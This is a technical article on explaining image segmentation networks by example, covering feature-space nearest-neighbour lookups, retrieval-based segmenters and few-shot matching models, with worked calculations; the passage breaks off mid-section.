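# Example-based explanations of image segmentation and other pixel-wise predictions

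## Pixel-wise predictions and what it means to explain one by example

Semantic segmentation is the computer-vision task of assigning a class label, such as road, cow or sky, to every pixel of an image. Doctors use it to outline organs in scans, and driving systems use it to find the road. It is one of several dense prediction tasks, in which a model outputs a value for each pixel. Another is estimating the distance to every visible surface. Neural networks now do most of this work, but they output labels without explaining them. An example-based explanation accounts for the label of a region in a new image by showing regions of images from which the network learned. We call the region being explained the query region, the region offered as an explanation a training region, and the claimed relation between them a link.

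### From pixels to a map of labels

A segmentation network might receive a photograph of a cow standing on a road, 512 pixels wide and 512 high. Its layers shrink the grid and lengthen the description at each point, perhaps producing a grid of 64 by 64 locations with a vector of 256 numbers at each. This grid of vectors is called the feature map. According to *Rethinking Semantic Segmentation* (2022), builders commonly get the layers that produce it, called the encoder, by taking a network already trained to classify whole images and removing its classification layer.

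A small classifier then works on every location separately. For the vector $z_u$ at location $u$ it computes one score per class $c$,

$$g_c(u) = w_c \cdot z_u + b_c,$$

where the weights $w_c$ and the offset $b_c$ come from training. That gives scores at 4,096 locations for an image of 262,144 pixels. The network therefore enlarges the grid of scores eightfold in each direction, interpolating between neighbours, and gives each pixel the class with the highest score. Some designs, among them the widely used U-Net, enlarge the grid in several learned steps and bring back detail from earlier layers on the way. In either design no training image takes part in the computation. Whatever the network retains of its training data sits in its weights.

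The receptive field of a vector on the cow's flank is the set of all input pixels that can affect it. In a deep network, this set can cover most of the photograph, including the road. Two patches of identical brown hide can therefore have different vectors because their surroundings differ.

### Two scores for overlap

If the photograph is shrunk to 100 pixels, human annotators might mark 40 of them as cow and the network 50, with 36 pixels in common. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the shared area by the area that either one covers, which for the cow is 36 / (40 + 50 − 36) = 36/54, or 0.67. For the background, the shared area is 46 pixels and the combined area 64, which gives 0.72. Mean IoU (mIoU) is the average over the classes, here 0.69. The Dice score is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas, so for the cow it is 72/90 = 0.80. Dice is never lower than IoU for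 the same pair of areas, so comparing a Dice score in one paper with an IoU in another is misleading.

Lieb and Kaszta (2025), in *Explainable image segmentation with wavelet-network*, test three small segmentation models on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes. The models have receptive fields of 8×8, 10×10 and 16×16 pixels and reach test mIoUs of 38.2, 33.86 and 39.21 percent, respectively. They cite 67 percent for ProtoSeg, a related model with a deep encoder. The models differ in much besides the receptive field, so the gap does not measure how much a larger receptive field helps.

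### Choosing what to explain

An image classifier outputs one label to explain, while a segmentation network outputs hundreds of thousands, one for each pixel. In principle, any method for explaining classifiers applies directly to each pixel, because labelling a pixel is a classification problem. But a person would then have to inspect thousands of explanations for a single class in a single image, as Gipiškis, Tsai and Kurasova (2024) point out in *Explainable AI (XAI) in Image Segmentation in Medicine, Industry, and Beyond*.

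The usual remedy is to collapse many outputs into one number. One picks a set of pixels $A$ and a class $c$ and adds up the scores,

$$g_{c,A} = \sum_{u \in A} g_c(u),$$

and then explains the sum. $A$ can be a single pixel, one segment, or every pixel that received the class. Variants abound. Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, average the class probability over the region instead of summing raw scores. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2022), in *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*, give each output pixel its own weight, with zero outside the region of interest, and use this to explain a whole bus in one case and only its wheels in another.

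The choice of which pixels to explain matters because different parts of one object can have different explanations. *Grid Saliency for Context Explanations of Semantic Segmentation* (Hoyer, Munoz and colleagues, 2019) shows a cyclist whose legs the network correctly labelled "rider" but whose upper body it wrongly labelled "person". The bicycle mattered for the label of the legs but not for that of the upper body. A single explanation of the whole figure would have obscured this difference, which accounts for the error.

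An explanation computed for a chosen region may not be specific to that region. Seg-Grad-CAM, an early method for segmentation, weights each channel of a feature map by how strongly the region's summed score responds to it. Hasany, Petitjean and Mériaudeau (2023) object in *Seg-XRes-CAM* that this weighting ignores spatial information. Each channel has a single weight for the whole image, so the explanation can also highlight similar features far from the region.

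Another question is which layer to examine. In a classifier, the last convolutional layer is the natural choice because it summarizes the image and alone determines the output. Hasany, Mériaudeau and Petitjean (2024), in *MiSuRe is all you need to explain your image segmentation*, argue that a U-Net has no such layer. Its narrowest layer, the bottleneck, summarizes the image but is only one of the routes to the output, while the layer just before the output determines the labels but does not summarize the image. Methods that compare regions by their feature vectors have the same problem, because they must take the vectors from some layer.

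### Where heat maps stop

Most explanations of segmentation are heat maps, which colour each input pixel by its contribution to the output. Heat maps are useful for classifiers because they show where in the image the evidence for a label is, which the label itself doesn't indicate. A segmentation mask already shows where the object is. Dreyer and colleagues find that heat maps for segmentation "typically resemble" the predicted mask, and a map that repeats the mask adds very little to it.

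Heat maps are informative when they highlight regions outside the segmented object. In one image that Dreyer and colleagues analyse, the network relies partly on a hurdle to segment a horse. The MiSuRe method tests for such dependence by blacking out everything except the predicted object and running the network again. If the new prediction overlaps the old one with a Dice score above 0.9, the object alone was sufficient. Otherwise, the method widens the visible area step by step until the score exceeds 0.9.

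Hoyer and colleagues found a real photograph of a cow on a road in which the network labelled the cow as a horse. Their method keeps the object visible, erases its surroundings, and searches for the smallest part of the surroundings that restores the original score when put back. In this case, that part was the road. With the surroundings removed, the network labelled the cow correctly.

Hoyer and colleagues conclude that the example shows a bias in the training data, in which horses are more likely than cows to stand on roads. That is plausible, but the heat map cannot establish it, because the map marks a stretch of road in one photograph and the claim is about thousands of others. Checking the claim requires looking at those other photographs. An example-based explanation starts with them, and would show the reader the particular training regions behind the label "horse".

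Sakib and colleagues complain that researchers almost always judge segmentation heat maps by visual plausibility, without checking that the highlighted pixels affect the prediction. They ran such a check on three networks by covering the top-ranked 20 percent of pixels inside the object and measuring how far the class probability fell. Maps made by masking patches of the image and recording the effect did best. Gradient-based maps did worse, though they were quicker to compute and more stable under small changes to the image. An explanation that pairs matching image regions may also show the wrong regions, and it needs checking just as much because such pairs look at least as convincing as heat maps.

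### Three meanings of one sentence

"The network labelled this region *horse* because of that region in a training image" can be three different claims.

The link between a predicted region and a training region can be one of similarity, meaning that the network's vectors for the two regions lie close together. To find such links, one stores the vectors of the training images and looks up the nearest. Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, a survey of explanations that use real training examples, stress that the space in which one measures distance matters. Distances between raw pixels reveal something about the data but very little about the model, so recent methods measure distance in the model's feature space. Even there, similarity does not imply that the training region helped produce the label, because an image the network was not trained on could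 also be the nearest.

An example-based explanation can be a claim about computation, meaning that the model produced the label by comparing the query region with the stored example. This requires a model that works by comparison. One kind is a network with built-in prototypes, which are stored vectors that stand for recurring parts. Another is the kind of matching model that *Matching-Based Few-Shot Semantic Segmentation Models Are Interpretable by Design* (2025) examines, which labels a new image using a few annotated support images supplied at prediction time. The ordinary network described above makes no such comparison, because its classifier uses $w_c$ and $b_c$ rather than stored examples.

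It can also be a claim of influence, meaning that the trained network would have made a different prediction without that region in the training data. Poché and colleagues describe similar examples as the points closest to the query, and influential examples as points that bend the boundary between classes, wherever they lie. Removing the region and retraining the network would show whether the claim is true, but this usually takes so much computation that researchers estimate the effect instead.

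An invented model, simple enough to compute by hand, shows how much the answers can differ. Its feature map holds one number per region. Training averages the numbers for each class and stores the training region whose number is closest to the average as that class's exemplar. The model then gives a query the label of the nearer exemplar. The query here is the cow on the road, which has the value 38.

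| Training region | Label given by annotators | Feature value | Distance from query |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | cow | 2 | 36 |
| B | cow | 5 | 33 |
| C | cow | 8 | 30 |
| D | cow | 35 | 3 |
| E | horse | 10 | 28 |
| F | horse | 50 | 12 |
| G | horse | 60 | 22 |
| H | horse | 90 | 52 |
| J | horse | 110 | 72 |

The cow average is 12.5, so the model stores C. The horse average is 64, so it stores G. The query lies 30 away from C and 22 away from G, and the model outputs "horse".

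The explanation by similarity is D, at a distance of 3. D is a cow, but the model mislabels it "horse" too, because it lies 25 from G and 27 from C. The explanation by computation is G, the stored exemplar nearest the query. The explanation by influence is E. Removing E from the training set raises the horse average to 77.5, so the model stores H instead of G. The query is then 52 from the horse exemplar and still 30 from C, so the model labels it "cow". Removing any other single region does not correct the label.

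E is labelled "horse" but its value lies among those of the cows, as could happen if an annotator had clicked the wrong class. A developer who wanted to repair the model would need to find E, but neither the nearest neighbour nor the winning exemplar leads to it. Someone auditing how the model produced the label at prediction time would need G. The invented model is also simpler than a real one. Its feature values stay the same when a region is removed, whereas retraining a real network changes the vectors of every region, so distances in the finished network are an even poorer guide to influence. The three kinds of link can coincide in a given case, but they don't have to, and an explanation that doesn't state which kind it uses is very hard to test.

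### A small literature

Explaining segmentation and explaining by example are both well-established research areas, but they are seldom combined. Gipiškis and colleagues sort the methods for explaining segmentation into five families: prototype-based, gradient-based, perturbation-based, counterfactual and architecture-based. Only the prototype-based family relies on examples from the dataset. Gipiškis and colleagues call its extensions to segmentation "few" and discuss two, ProtoSeg and a model for satellite images of floods. A year later, in *Post-Hoc Explainable Semantic Image Segmentation*, Gipiškis (2025) still described explaining segmentation in general as underexplored compared with explaining classification.

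Surveys of example-based explanation lean towards classification. Poché and colleagues cover similar examples, contrastive examples, influential training data, prototypes and concepts, and note that contrastive methods and prototype-based models are both used mainly for classification. *Explainable Deep Learning Methods in Medical Image Classification* (Patrício, Neves and Teixeira, 2022) treats example-based explanation as a standard category alongside visual and textual explanation, but it covers diagnosis from whole images, which involves no segmentation.

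In *This looks like what?*, Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025) review 53 papers, 42 of them on images, about models that classify by comparing parts of an input with learned prototypes. They conclude that such models remain underexplored beyond fine-grained recognition, the task of distinguishing similar classes such as bird species. Their review excludes workshop papers and most smaller venues, so it probably misses some work on segmentation. New methods keep appearing, such as *PiPS* (2026), which derives prototypes from a trained segmentation network. The evidence on similarity and influence links still comes largely from classifiers, where one vector often summarises the whole image and there is no need to choose which pixels to explain.

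## Looking up the nearest training regions in feature space

A link of similarity is the easiest kind to compute, because it needs only the finished network and its training images. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021), a review of methods for text, describes how to look up the nearest training examples for a whole input. For a segmentation network, the same procedure has to work on regions:

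1. Choose the layer whose feature map will supply the vectors.
2. Run every training image through the network once. For each location, store the vector, its position, the annotators' label and the label that the network itself predicts there.
3. Run the new image through the network and average the vectors $z_u$ over the locations $u$ in the query region $R$, which gives $q = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{u \in R} z_u$.
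4. Compute the cosine similarity between $q$ and every stored vector $t$, $s = \frac{q \cdot t}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert t\rVert}$. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.
5. Show the training regions with the highest similarity, each with its two labels.

A stored vector can represent either a single location, which the display shows as a small patch, or the average over a whole annotated segment. Small objects are hard to represent either way. In the 64 by 64 grid of the earlier example, each location covers 8 by 8 pixels. A distant pole three pixels wide is too narrow to fill a location, so its vector always mixes pole and background.

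### A lookup by hand

Suppose the query region is a brown cat that covers two locations, whose feature vectors are (0.2, 0.9) and (1.0, 0.7). Their average is $q = (0.6, 0.8)$. The index holds three training regions.

| Training region | Vector | Cosine similarity to $q$ | Weight in the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey cat | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.96 | 81.4% |
| White cat | (0, 1) | 0.80 | 16.4% |
| Brown dog | (1, 0) | 0.60 | 2.2% |

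All these vectors have length 1, so the similarity $s$ is the dot product. For the grey cat it is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96. The last column shows each region's weight in the vote, given by the softmax formula as $e^{s/T}$ divided by the sum of these terms over all regions. The temperature $T$ controls how strongly the vote favours the closest match. At $T = 0.1$, the two cats together have about 98 percent of the weight.

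That figure depends on the formula used to weight the votes, so it should not be read as the network's confidence. At $T = 1$, the same similarities give "cat" only 73 percent. *DINO-KNN* (2026), a segmenter that predicts from neighbours, weights each vote by $1/(1-s)$, which would give 92 percent here. It is better to show a reader the similarities and the labels of the retrieved regions.

Cosine similarity also ignores a vector's length, which can affect the class the network predicts. Suppose the classifier scores "dog" as the first number in the vector and "cat" as twice that number minus 3. The vectors (1, 0) and (4, 0) have a cosine similarity of 1, but the first is labeled dog (1 for dog, −1 for cat) and the second is labeled cat (4 for dog, 5 for cat). Euclidean distance, which several of the methods below use, would separate the two vectors.

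### How the layer and the averaging change the ranking

An earlier layer of the same network might respond mostly to colour. There the query could have the vector (0.8, 0.6), the brown dog (0.6, 0.8), the grey cat (1, 0) and the white cat (0, 1). The dog now comes first with a similarity of 0.96, and the softmax vote gives "cat" only 19 percent. Both lists correctly show which regions are near the query at their own layer, but a reader who sees only one could mistake it for how the network as a whole represents the region.

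Dong, Boström and colleagues (2025), in *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much the choice of layer matters for image classification. They trained ResNet18, a standard convolutional network, on three datasets of small images. For each of its 20 convolutional layers, they replaced the network's output with a vote among the nearest training images. For a photograph of a blue car on a white background, the early layers retrieved images with similar colours and textures. Middle layers retrieved cars with a similar bonnet and headlights. In the deepest layers, some retrieved images shared little with the query beyond wheels and the general form of a vehicle.

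The choice of layer affected accuracy much more than the number of neighbours did. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the vote matched the network's accuracy at layers 16 and 19 but was much less accurate at layer 15. Choosing a layer close to the output therefore does not guarantee an accurate vote. The choice is even harder in a U-Net, because no single layer both summarises the image and determines the labels.

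Combining layers avoids having to pick one. Rathore and Tadepalli (2025), in *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence*, enlarge the feature maps of several layers to a common size and join them into one long vector per location. They raise the cosine similarity to a power, which widens the gap between good and mediocre matches, and then favour matches whose shift in position agrees with that of the other matches, since a beak, for example, should move with its head. They transferred part labels such as "head" or "wing" from annotated images to new ones with an average accuracy of 84.28 percent over 158 categories. This accuracy shows that the matches make sense to people, but not that the classifier being explained relies on the matched parts. The classifier also doesn't perform the position check, which was added for the matching.

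How the vectors are combined also affects the ranking. Taking the larger value of each number in the two cat vectors, instead of their mean, changes the query to (1.0, 0.9) and moves the brown dog ahead of the white cat into second place. A single long vector can even change the nearest neighbour. Suppose a region has four locations, three with the vector (0, 1) and one, perhaps on a shiny collar, with (12, 0). The plain average is (3, 0.75), and its nearest neighbour is the dog, with a similarity of 0.97. Scaling every vector to length 1 before averaging gives (0.25, 0.75), whose nearest neighbour is the white cat, with a similarity of 0.95, while the dog's similarity drops to 0.32.

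The average feature vector of a large, varied object, such as a bus with its wheels, windows and paintwork, may also lie close to a training region that has none of these. Matching each location separately avoids this, but it produces hundreds of matches that someone then has to summarise.

One can also weight the numbers in each vector by their importance for the label. *Twin Systems for DeepCBR* (2021) multiplies each activation by the weight that connects it to the predicted class, so that the search compares contributions to the decision and disregards features that don't affect it. An earlier overview, *The Twin-System Approach as One Generic Solution for XAI* (2019), reports that DeepLIFT, which scores each unit by how much it changed the output relative to a reference input, worked best among the weightings compared. Both works concern classification, but a segmentation network has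 the same kind of weights, $w_c$, at its last layer. The weighting favours neighbours that the network assigns to the same class as the query, so if all the displayed examples agree with the prediction, that is partly a result of the method and shouldn't count as independent support.

### Pairing a salient part with a training part

*Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting* (Kenny, Delaney and Keane, 2023) presents the most developed method of this kind and proposes two algorithms. The method is designed for image classifiers, which label the whole image, so it must first find the part of the image that mattered to the prediction.

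The latent algorithm works on the last convolutional feature map. A heat map method, for which they recommend class activation mapping (CAM), gives every location a saliency $M$, its importance for the predicted class. The algorithm takes the vector $\omega$ at the most salient location of the test image and retrieves the 50 training images that are most similar as wholes. It then searches every location $(i, j)$ of every retrieved image $n$ for the vector $C_{n,i,j}$ that minimises

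$$\lVert \omega - C_{n,i,j} \rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad M_{n,i,j} > \frac{\max(M_n)}{\alpha}.$$

The condition excludes training locations that look similar but contributed little to the classification of their own image. At the recommended $\alpha = 5$, a location's saliency must be more than a fifth of the highest saliency in its image. On a grid of 7 by 7 locations, the search covers at most 50 × 49 = 2,450 candidates.

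The superpixel algorithm also works for networks without convolutional layers. It divides an image into patches of similar colour, called superpixels, blanks out everything except one patch, enlarges that patch to full size and runs it through the network. The second-to-last layer's output is the vector that represents the patch. In the training images, a patch's saliency is the score the network gives that patch alone for the class it originally predicted. The superpixel algorithm took about 60 seconds per explanation on an ordinary processor, compared with 2 seconds for the latent algorithm. It also suits segmentation less well, because a wheel enlarged on a blank background produces a vector that the network never computes when it labels the intact street.

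Kenny and colleagues describe the matched region as where the network "learned" the feature. In one of their examples, the network labels a zebra as a fence, and the superpixel algorithm links blue background and grass in the photograph to similar patches in training images of fences. Both algorithms find matches by minimising a distance, which establishes similarity, but "learned" implies that the training region influenced the network. They offer some evidence of influence from an experiment in which they blanked out salient regions in the training images, trained the networks further on the altered images, and measured test accuracy. On CUB-200, a dataset of bird species, accuracy fell to 45.86 percent when they blanked out superpixels with positive saliency and to 61.55 percent when they blanked out random regions. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of everyday objects, the gap was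 small, at 65.68 against 68.41 percent. Salient regions as a group therefore matter for what a network learns, but the experiment did not test regions individually, so it cannot show that the patch of grass paired with the zebra caused the label "fence".

They also ran a user study with 163 participants. Each person saw 24 misclassified and 8 correctly classified images, each next to its nearest training image, and rated from 1 to 5 whether the program's label was correct. For half of the misclassified images, boxes marked the matched parts. Their main reported result compares boxed images in one set with boxed images in the other, which scored 1.93 and 1.77 ($p = 0.03$). This difference is weak evidence about the effect of the boxes, because both groups of images had them and, according to a footnote, the higher-scoring set was rated higher in general.

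After seeing the data, Kenny and colleagues added a second analysis of ambiguous images, such as a pot pie decorated with lemons that the network labelled "lemon". In one of the two sets, the boxes raised the average rating of such images from 2.83 to 3.04. The $p$-value was 0.036 on a one-tailed test, but a two-tailed test would miss the usual threshold of 0.05. Kenny and colleagues consider the shift appropriate because "lemon" is a defensible label for that picture. But it also means that participants became more accepting of labels the dataset counts as wrong, and Kenny and colleagues acknowledge the ethical concern. The study leaves open whether boxes help people spot a network's mistakes, which is probably what someone checking a segmentation would want.

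### Checking the matches with a vote

A lookup always returns matches, even at a layer that has little effect on the network's output. One way to test the matches is to take a vote among them and compare the result with the network's labels. If the two agree, the matches carry the information the labels depend on. A simple model that imitates a complicated one in this way is called a surrogate.

The most careful work on such surrogates concerns text. Schmaltz (2021), in *Detecting Local Insights from Global Labels*, studied a network that marks each word of a sentence as correct or as part of a grammatical error. Like segmentation, the task requires a label for every position, and the vector for a word depends on the sentence around it. For each word, the surrogate finds the eight nearest words in a database and computes

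$$\beta + \sum_{k=1}^{8} w_k \left(\tanh(g_k) + \gamma\, y_k\right), \qquad w_k = \frac{e^{-d_k/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{8} e^{-d_j/\tau}}.$$

Here $d_k$ is the Euclidean distance to neighbour $k$, $g_k$ is the network's score for that neighbour, and $y_k$ is its true label, +1 for an error and −1 otherwise. A positive total marks the word as an error. Only $\beta$, $\gamma$ and $\tau$ are adjustable, and Schmaltz fitted them to the network's outputs instead of the true labels, because the surrogate is meant to reproduce the network's predictions, including its mistakes.

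For the network trained on word-level labels, the surrogate agreed with the network on 97.0 percent of 14,867 held-out words, but a surrogate that never flagged anything would agree with it about 94 percent of the time. About 15 percent of words in the test set are errors, and the network finds 31 percent of these with a precision of 75 percent, so it flags only roughly 6 percent of all words. Schmaltz also reports an $F_{0.5}$ score of 75.9 out of 100 for agreement, which considers only the flagged words and penalises false flags more than missed ones. In segmentation, overall agreement is similarly misleading wherever background fills most of the image, so one should compare the surrogate's map with the network's class by class, for instance by IoU.

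The network and the surrogate also disagreed more often where one of them was wrong. Neighbours therefore describe the network least well on its errors, which are what most people would want explained. But the disagreement is useful as a warning that a prediction may be unreliable.

The vote has to be compared with the network's labels, not the annotators', to test how well it describes the network. Dong and colleagues show that their vote is as accurate as ResNet18, and on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, it was more accurate at every layer but one. A vote that is more accurate than the network must differ from it on some images, so high accuracy doesn't show that the vote describes the network well.

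Even complete agreement would not prove that the network used the matched examples. Votes over two indexes, each built from a different half of the training images, might reproduce the network's labels equally well with entirely different examples, and their agreement would give no reason to prefer one set of examples over the other. Examples can even improve the vote without having influenced the network. Schmaltz added 50,000 news sentences to the database of a network that had never been trained on them, and the surrogate's $F_{0.5}$ against the true labels rose from 41.0 to 52.6 on a test set that included news.

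In an earlier preprint of the 2021 paper, Schmaltz cautioned that the approach is unsuitable for explaining a model "in the formal sense" and offered the matches as a tool for analysing models and data. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (2022) warns that examples chosen after the fact could be highly unfaithful. It describes image classifiers that compare patches of the query with patches of training images, and tests them with 709 users. A high agreement score is best read as a minimum requirement, since a lookup without one describes something other than the network's decisions.

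The method extends to more than two classes. *Approximate Conditional Coverage & Calibration via Neural Model Approximations* (Schmaltz and Rasooly, 2022) applies it to text and protein sequences, using 25 neighbours and $2C + 1$ parameters for $C$ classes. A segmentation task with 19 classes would need only 39 parameters.

### The size of the index

Storing a vector for every location takes space. With 10,000 training images, a grid of 32 by 32 = 1,024 locations and 768 numbers of two bytes at each, the index needs

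$$10{,}000 \times 1{,}024 \times 768 \times 2 \approx 15.7 \text{ billion bytes},$$

or about 16 GB. A million images would need 1.6 terabytes. Comparing one query with all 10.24 million vectors takes about 7.9 billion multiplications, which a modern graphics processor can do in well under a second. Each additional layer needs its own index, and retraining the network makes all of them obsolete.

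Storing one average feature vector per annotated segment takes far less space. At ten segments per image, the index shrinks to 154 megabytes, but a search can no longer match the wheel of one bus with the wheel of another.

Another way to save work is to compare whole images first. *Patch Correspondences for Interpreting Pixel-level CNNs* (2017) keeps the training images whose overall descriptors are closest to that of the new image and looks for matching patches only in those. Neighbouring patches tend to have neighbouring matches, so once the search has matched one patch, it saves time by trying the adjacent training patch for the adjacent query patch. However, the first stage may discard the image that contains the best match. For a cow on a road, the whole-image comparison may keep mostly road scenes and drop every cow in a meadow, and the final list would then seem to show that the network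 associates cows with roads. Kenny and colleagues' pool of 50 images carries the same risk, and they expect a larger pool to give better explanations.

Approximate search skips most of the comparisons and can miss the closest vector. Schmaltz used exact search to avoid adding this source of variation. Exact search is the better default for explanations, because a reader who is shown "the nearest training region" will assume it is the nearest one.

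### Near-duplicates and wrong labels

Training sets for segmentation often contain many frames from the same video or adjacent slices of the same scan. The five nearest regions may then all show the same parked car, which effectively gives the reader only one example. Overlapping patches within an image cause the same problem. A simple remedy is to allow only one match per image, and only one per video or patient.

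Duplicates distort votes too. In the cat example, adding ten more copies of the brown dog lowers the share for "cat" from 98 to 80 percent, although each region's similarity to the query stays the same. When the query comes from the training set, the search has to exclude the query's own image, or it will return the query itself with a similarity of 1.

Neighbours with wrong labels can be the most useful result of a search. *How Case Based Reasoning Explained Neural Networks* (2019) describes a handwritten 6 that a network classified as 0. The nearest training images looked like sixes but were labelled 0. In segmentation, such errors can affect part of an object, as when an annotator's outline of a cow includes a strip of road.

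Storing both the annotators' label and the network's prediction for every training region makes annotation errors easier to find. If a neighbour looks like a cow but both labels are "horse", the network has probably reproduced an annotation error. If the annotators wrote "cow" and the network predicts "horse", the network is making the same mistake on an image it was trained on, and correcting labels in that neighbourhood won't help. Schmaltz and Rasooly use the two labels to measure how reliable a prediction is. They count neighbours outward from the nearest, stopping at the first whose annotators' label or network prediction differs from the surrogate's output. In their experiments on text and proteins, predictions with a low count or a distant nearest neighbour were less reliable.

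## Models that segment by matching labelled examples

Some models label an image by comparing it with annotated examples, unlike the network that the votes in the previous section imitate. One can remove an example from these models, run them again without retraining, and see what changes.

The approach is older than deep segmentation networks. In 2009, Ce Liu, Jenny Yuen and Antonio Torralba introduced label transfer, which finds annotated photographs that resemble a new one, aligns them with it pixel by pixel and copies their labels to it. Where the copied labels differ, the method combines them and favours maps in which neighbouring pixels have the same label. Its successors replace its hand-designed descriptions of local edges with feature vectors from large pretrained networks.

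### A vote among stored patches

Sirko-Galouchenko, Gidaris and colleagues (2025), in *DIP*, use a procedure that is typical of recent work. They cut annotated images into small patches and store two things for each patch $i$. One is its feature vector $t_i$. The other is a label vector $y_i$, which gives the share of the patch that belongs to each class. For a patch $u$ of the new image, the model finds the 30 stored patches with the highest cosine similarity $s$ and averages their labels:

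$$\hat{y}_u = \sum_{i=1}^{30} a_{ui}\, y_i, \qquad a_{ui} = \frac{e^{s(z_u,\,t_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{30} e^{s(z_u,\,t_j)/\tau}}.$$

The temperature $\tau$ is 0.07. If the memory holds distances instead of class labels, the same formula predicts depth.

Here is the calculation for an invented memory of three patches.

| Stored patch | Similarity | Label | Weight | Contribution to "cow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
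| P | 0.90 | all cow | 0.665 | 0.665 |
| Q | 0.83 | 75% cow, 25% road | 0.245 | 0.184 |
| R | 0.76 | all road | 0.090 | 0 |

The contributions add up to the model's output for "cow", 0.849, so each patch's contribution to the vote doesn't have to be estimated. But a patch's contribution is not how much the output would fall without it. If we delete P, the weights of Q and R rise to 0.731 and 0.269, and the output for "cow" falls by 0.30, to 0.548. That fall is less than half of P's contribution. In a real memory, the 31st neighbour would also replace P, and if it closely resembled P, the output would hardly change.

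Sirko-Galouchenko and colleagues store 10,240,000 patch vectors per dataset, sampled at random from the training images, which is as many as in the 16 GB index of the previous section. Sampling does less harm here than in a similarity search on an ordinary network. The patches left out may include a closer match, but they had no part in the vote, so the neighbours shown are still the ones that produced the label.

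DIP adjusts the network so that neighbouring vectors more often share a class. It starts from DINOv2R, a network that learned from unlabelled images, and trains it on practice tasks that need no human annotation. To create these tasks, DIP divides photographs into segments using features from an image generator, then clusters the segments into 1,000 pseudo-classes. In each task, the network must segment one photograph by voting, using as examples another photograph that shares a pseudo-class with it and several that probably don't. Training takes five passes over COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, and less than nine hours on one graphics processor.

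Sirko-Galouchenko and colleagues tested the adjusted network on six segmentation datasets and one depth dataset. They also cut the annotated training data to as little as 1/128 on Pascal VOC and ADE20K, two standard segmentation datasets. They report that the network segments more accurately than DINOv2R, particularly when annotated images are scarce, and beats earlier methods of adjustment on most of the retrieval tasks.

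### Training a small classifier on retrieved examples

The examples need not vote directly. Aravanis, Stojnić and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieve and Segment*, use them to train a small classifier afresh for every new image. Their method builds on networks that place images and text in the same vector space, so that the word "cow" also has a vector. Such a network can segment from class names alone by giving each patch the class with the nearest text vector. Annotated support images then improve on this in five steps:

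1. For each support image and each class in it, average the patch vectors over the area of that class and store the result.
2. For every patch of the new image, retrieve the four nearest stored vectors, and pool everything retrieved.
3. For each class in the pool, average its stored vectors over all support images and mix the result with the text vector in six different proportions, which gives six more training examples per class.
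4. Train a linear classifier on all these vectors for 700 steps, with less weight on classes whose names match the image poorly.
5. Apply the classifier to the patches of the new image, or to regions proposed by SAM 2.1, a general-purpose segmentation model.

Training takes less than a second on a large graphics processor. The memory is small because it holds one vector for each class in each image. If images contain ten classes on average, 964 images need about 10,000 vectors, roughly a thousandth of the number that Sirko-Galouchenko and colleagues store.

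The following mIoU scores, in percent, are for features from the DINOv3 network with regions from SAM 2.1. The mean covers Pascal VOC, Cityscapes, ADE20K, Pascal Context, a food dataset and a bird dataset.

| Examples available | Annotated ADE20K images | ADE20K | Cityscapes | Mean of six datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class names only | 0 | 27.7 | 39.3 | 27.9 |
| Names and 1 image per class | 66 | 37.3 | 59.1 | 49.9 |
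| Names and 20 images per class | 964 | 47.8 | 61.7 | 61.9 |
| Full training set | about 20,000 | 63.0 | 87.0 | 73.4 |

The last row shows the best published network for each dataset, so the difference in annotation is not the only reason for the gap. On Cityscapes, going from one image per class to twenty adds only 2.6 points, which is still 25 points below full training.

Aravanis and colleagues ran the method without text, using a smaller network and six benchmarks that partly overlap with those above. mIoU fell by 7.48 points with one image per class, but by only 1.02 with ten. Text is therefore an important part of the evidence for a prediction when examples are few, and a display of retrieved examples leaves it out.

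They also replaced the retrieved vectors with others. Random vectors from the whole memory made the segmentation much worse. Random vectors from the retrieved classes harmed it less, and the most distant vectors from those classes harmed it most. So the choice of retrieved examples matters, at least for the group as a whole. An individual example may still have had little effect, since the search also returns classes that aren't in the image and step 4 is meant to reduce their weight. One could measure a single example's effect by deleting it and retraining the small classifier, which takes about a second.

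Adding examples can also show what the model picks up from them. After Aravanis and colleagues added a few photographs of one particular plate, the model could tell that plate from other plates. The same procedure failed with a swimsuit, because the model also marked part of an orange towel. The researchers suspect that the model relied on colour.

### Few-shot segmentation

In few-shot segmentation, the user gives the model one or a few example images, called support images, each with a mask that marks an object of some class. The model then has to mark objects of that class in a query image. Usually, the model was not trained on that class. Researchers call a task with one class and five support images a 1-way 5-shot task.

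Some few-shot models average the feature vectors inside the support image's mask into a single prototype and compare the query image with it. Matching-based models instead compare every location in the query with every location in every support image. On a 64 by 64 grid, this yields 4,096 × 4,096, or about 16.8 million, matching scores per support image. Further layers turn these scores into a mask for the query.

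The two standard benchmarks are Pascal-5i, which divides the 20 object classes of Pascal VOC into four groups of five, and COCO-20i, which divides the 80 classes of COCO into four groups of twenty. A model trains on three groups and is tested on the remaining one.

The user already has all of the support images, of which there are at most a handful, and so does not need to search for the relevant example. It is less obvious which parts of those images mattered to the prediction.

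### From matching scores to a map

*Matching-Based Few-Shot Semantic Segmentation Models Are Interpretable by Design*, by Pasquale De Marinis and colleagues, proposes a method called Affinity Explainer for finding these parts. It produces a heat map over the support images, unlike the heat maps described earlier, which cover the query image.

The method starts from the matching scores $\sigma^{(j)}_{u,i}$ between query location $u$ and support location $i$ at layer $j$. For each query location, a softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1 over all locations of all support images. The method then averages the shares over the query region $R$ and combines the layers:

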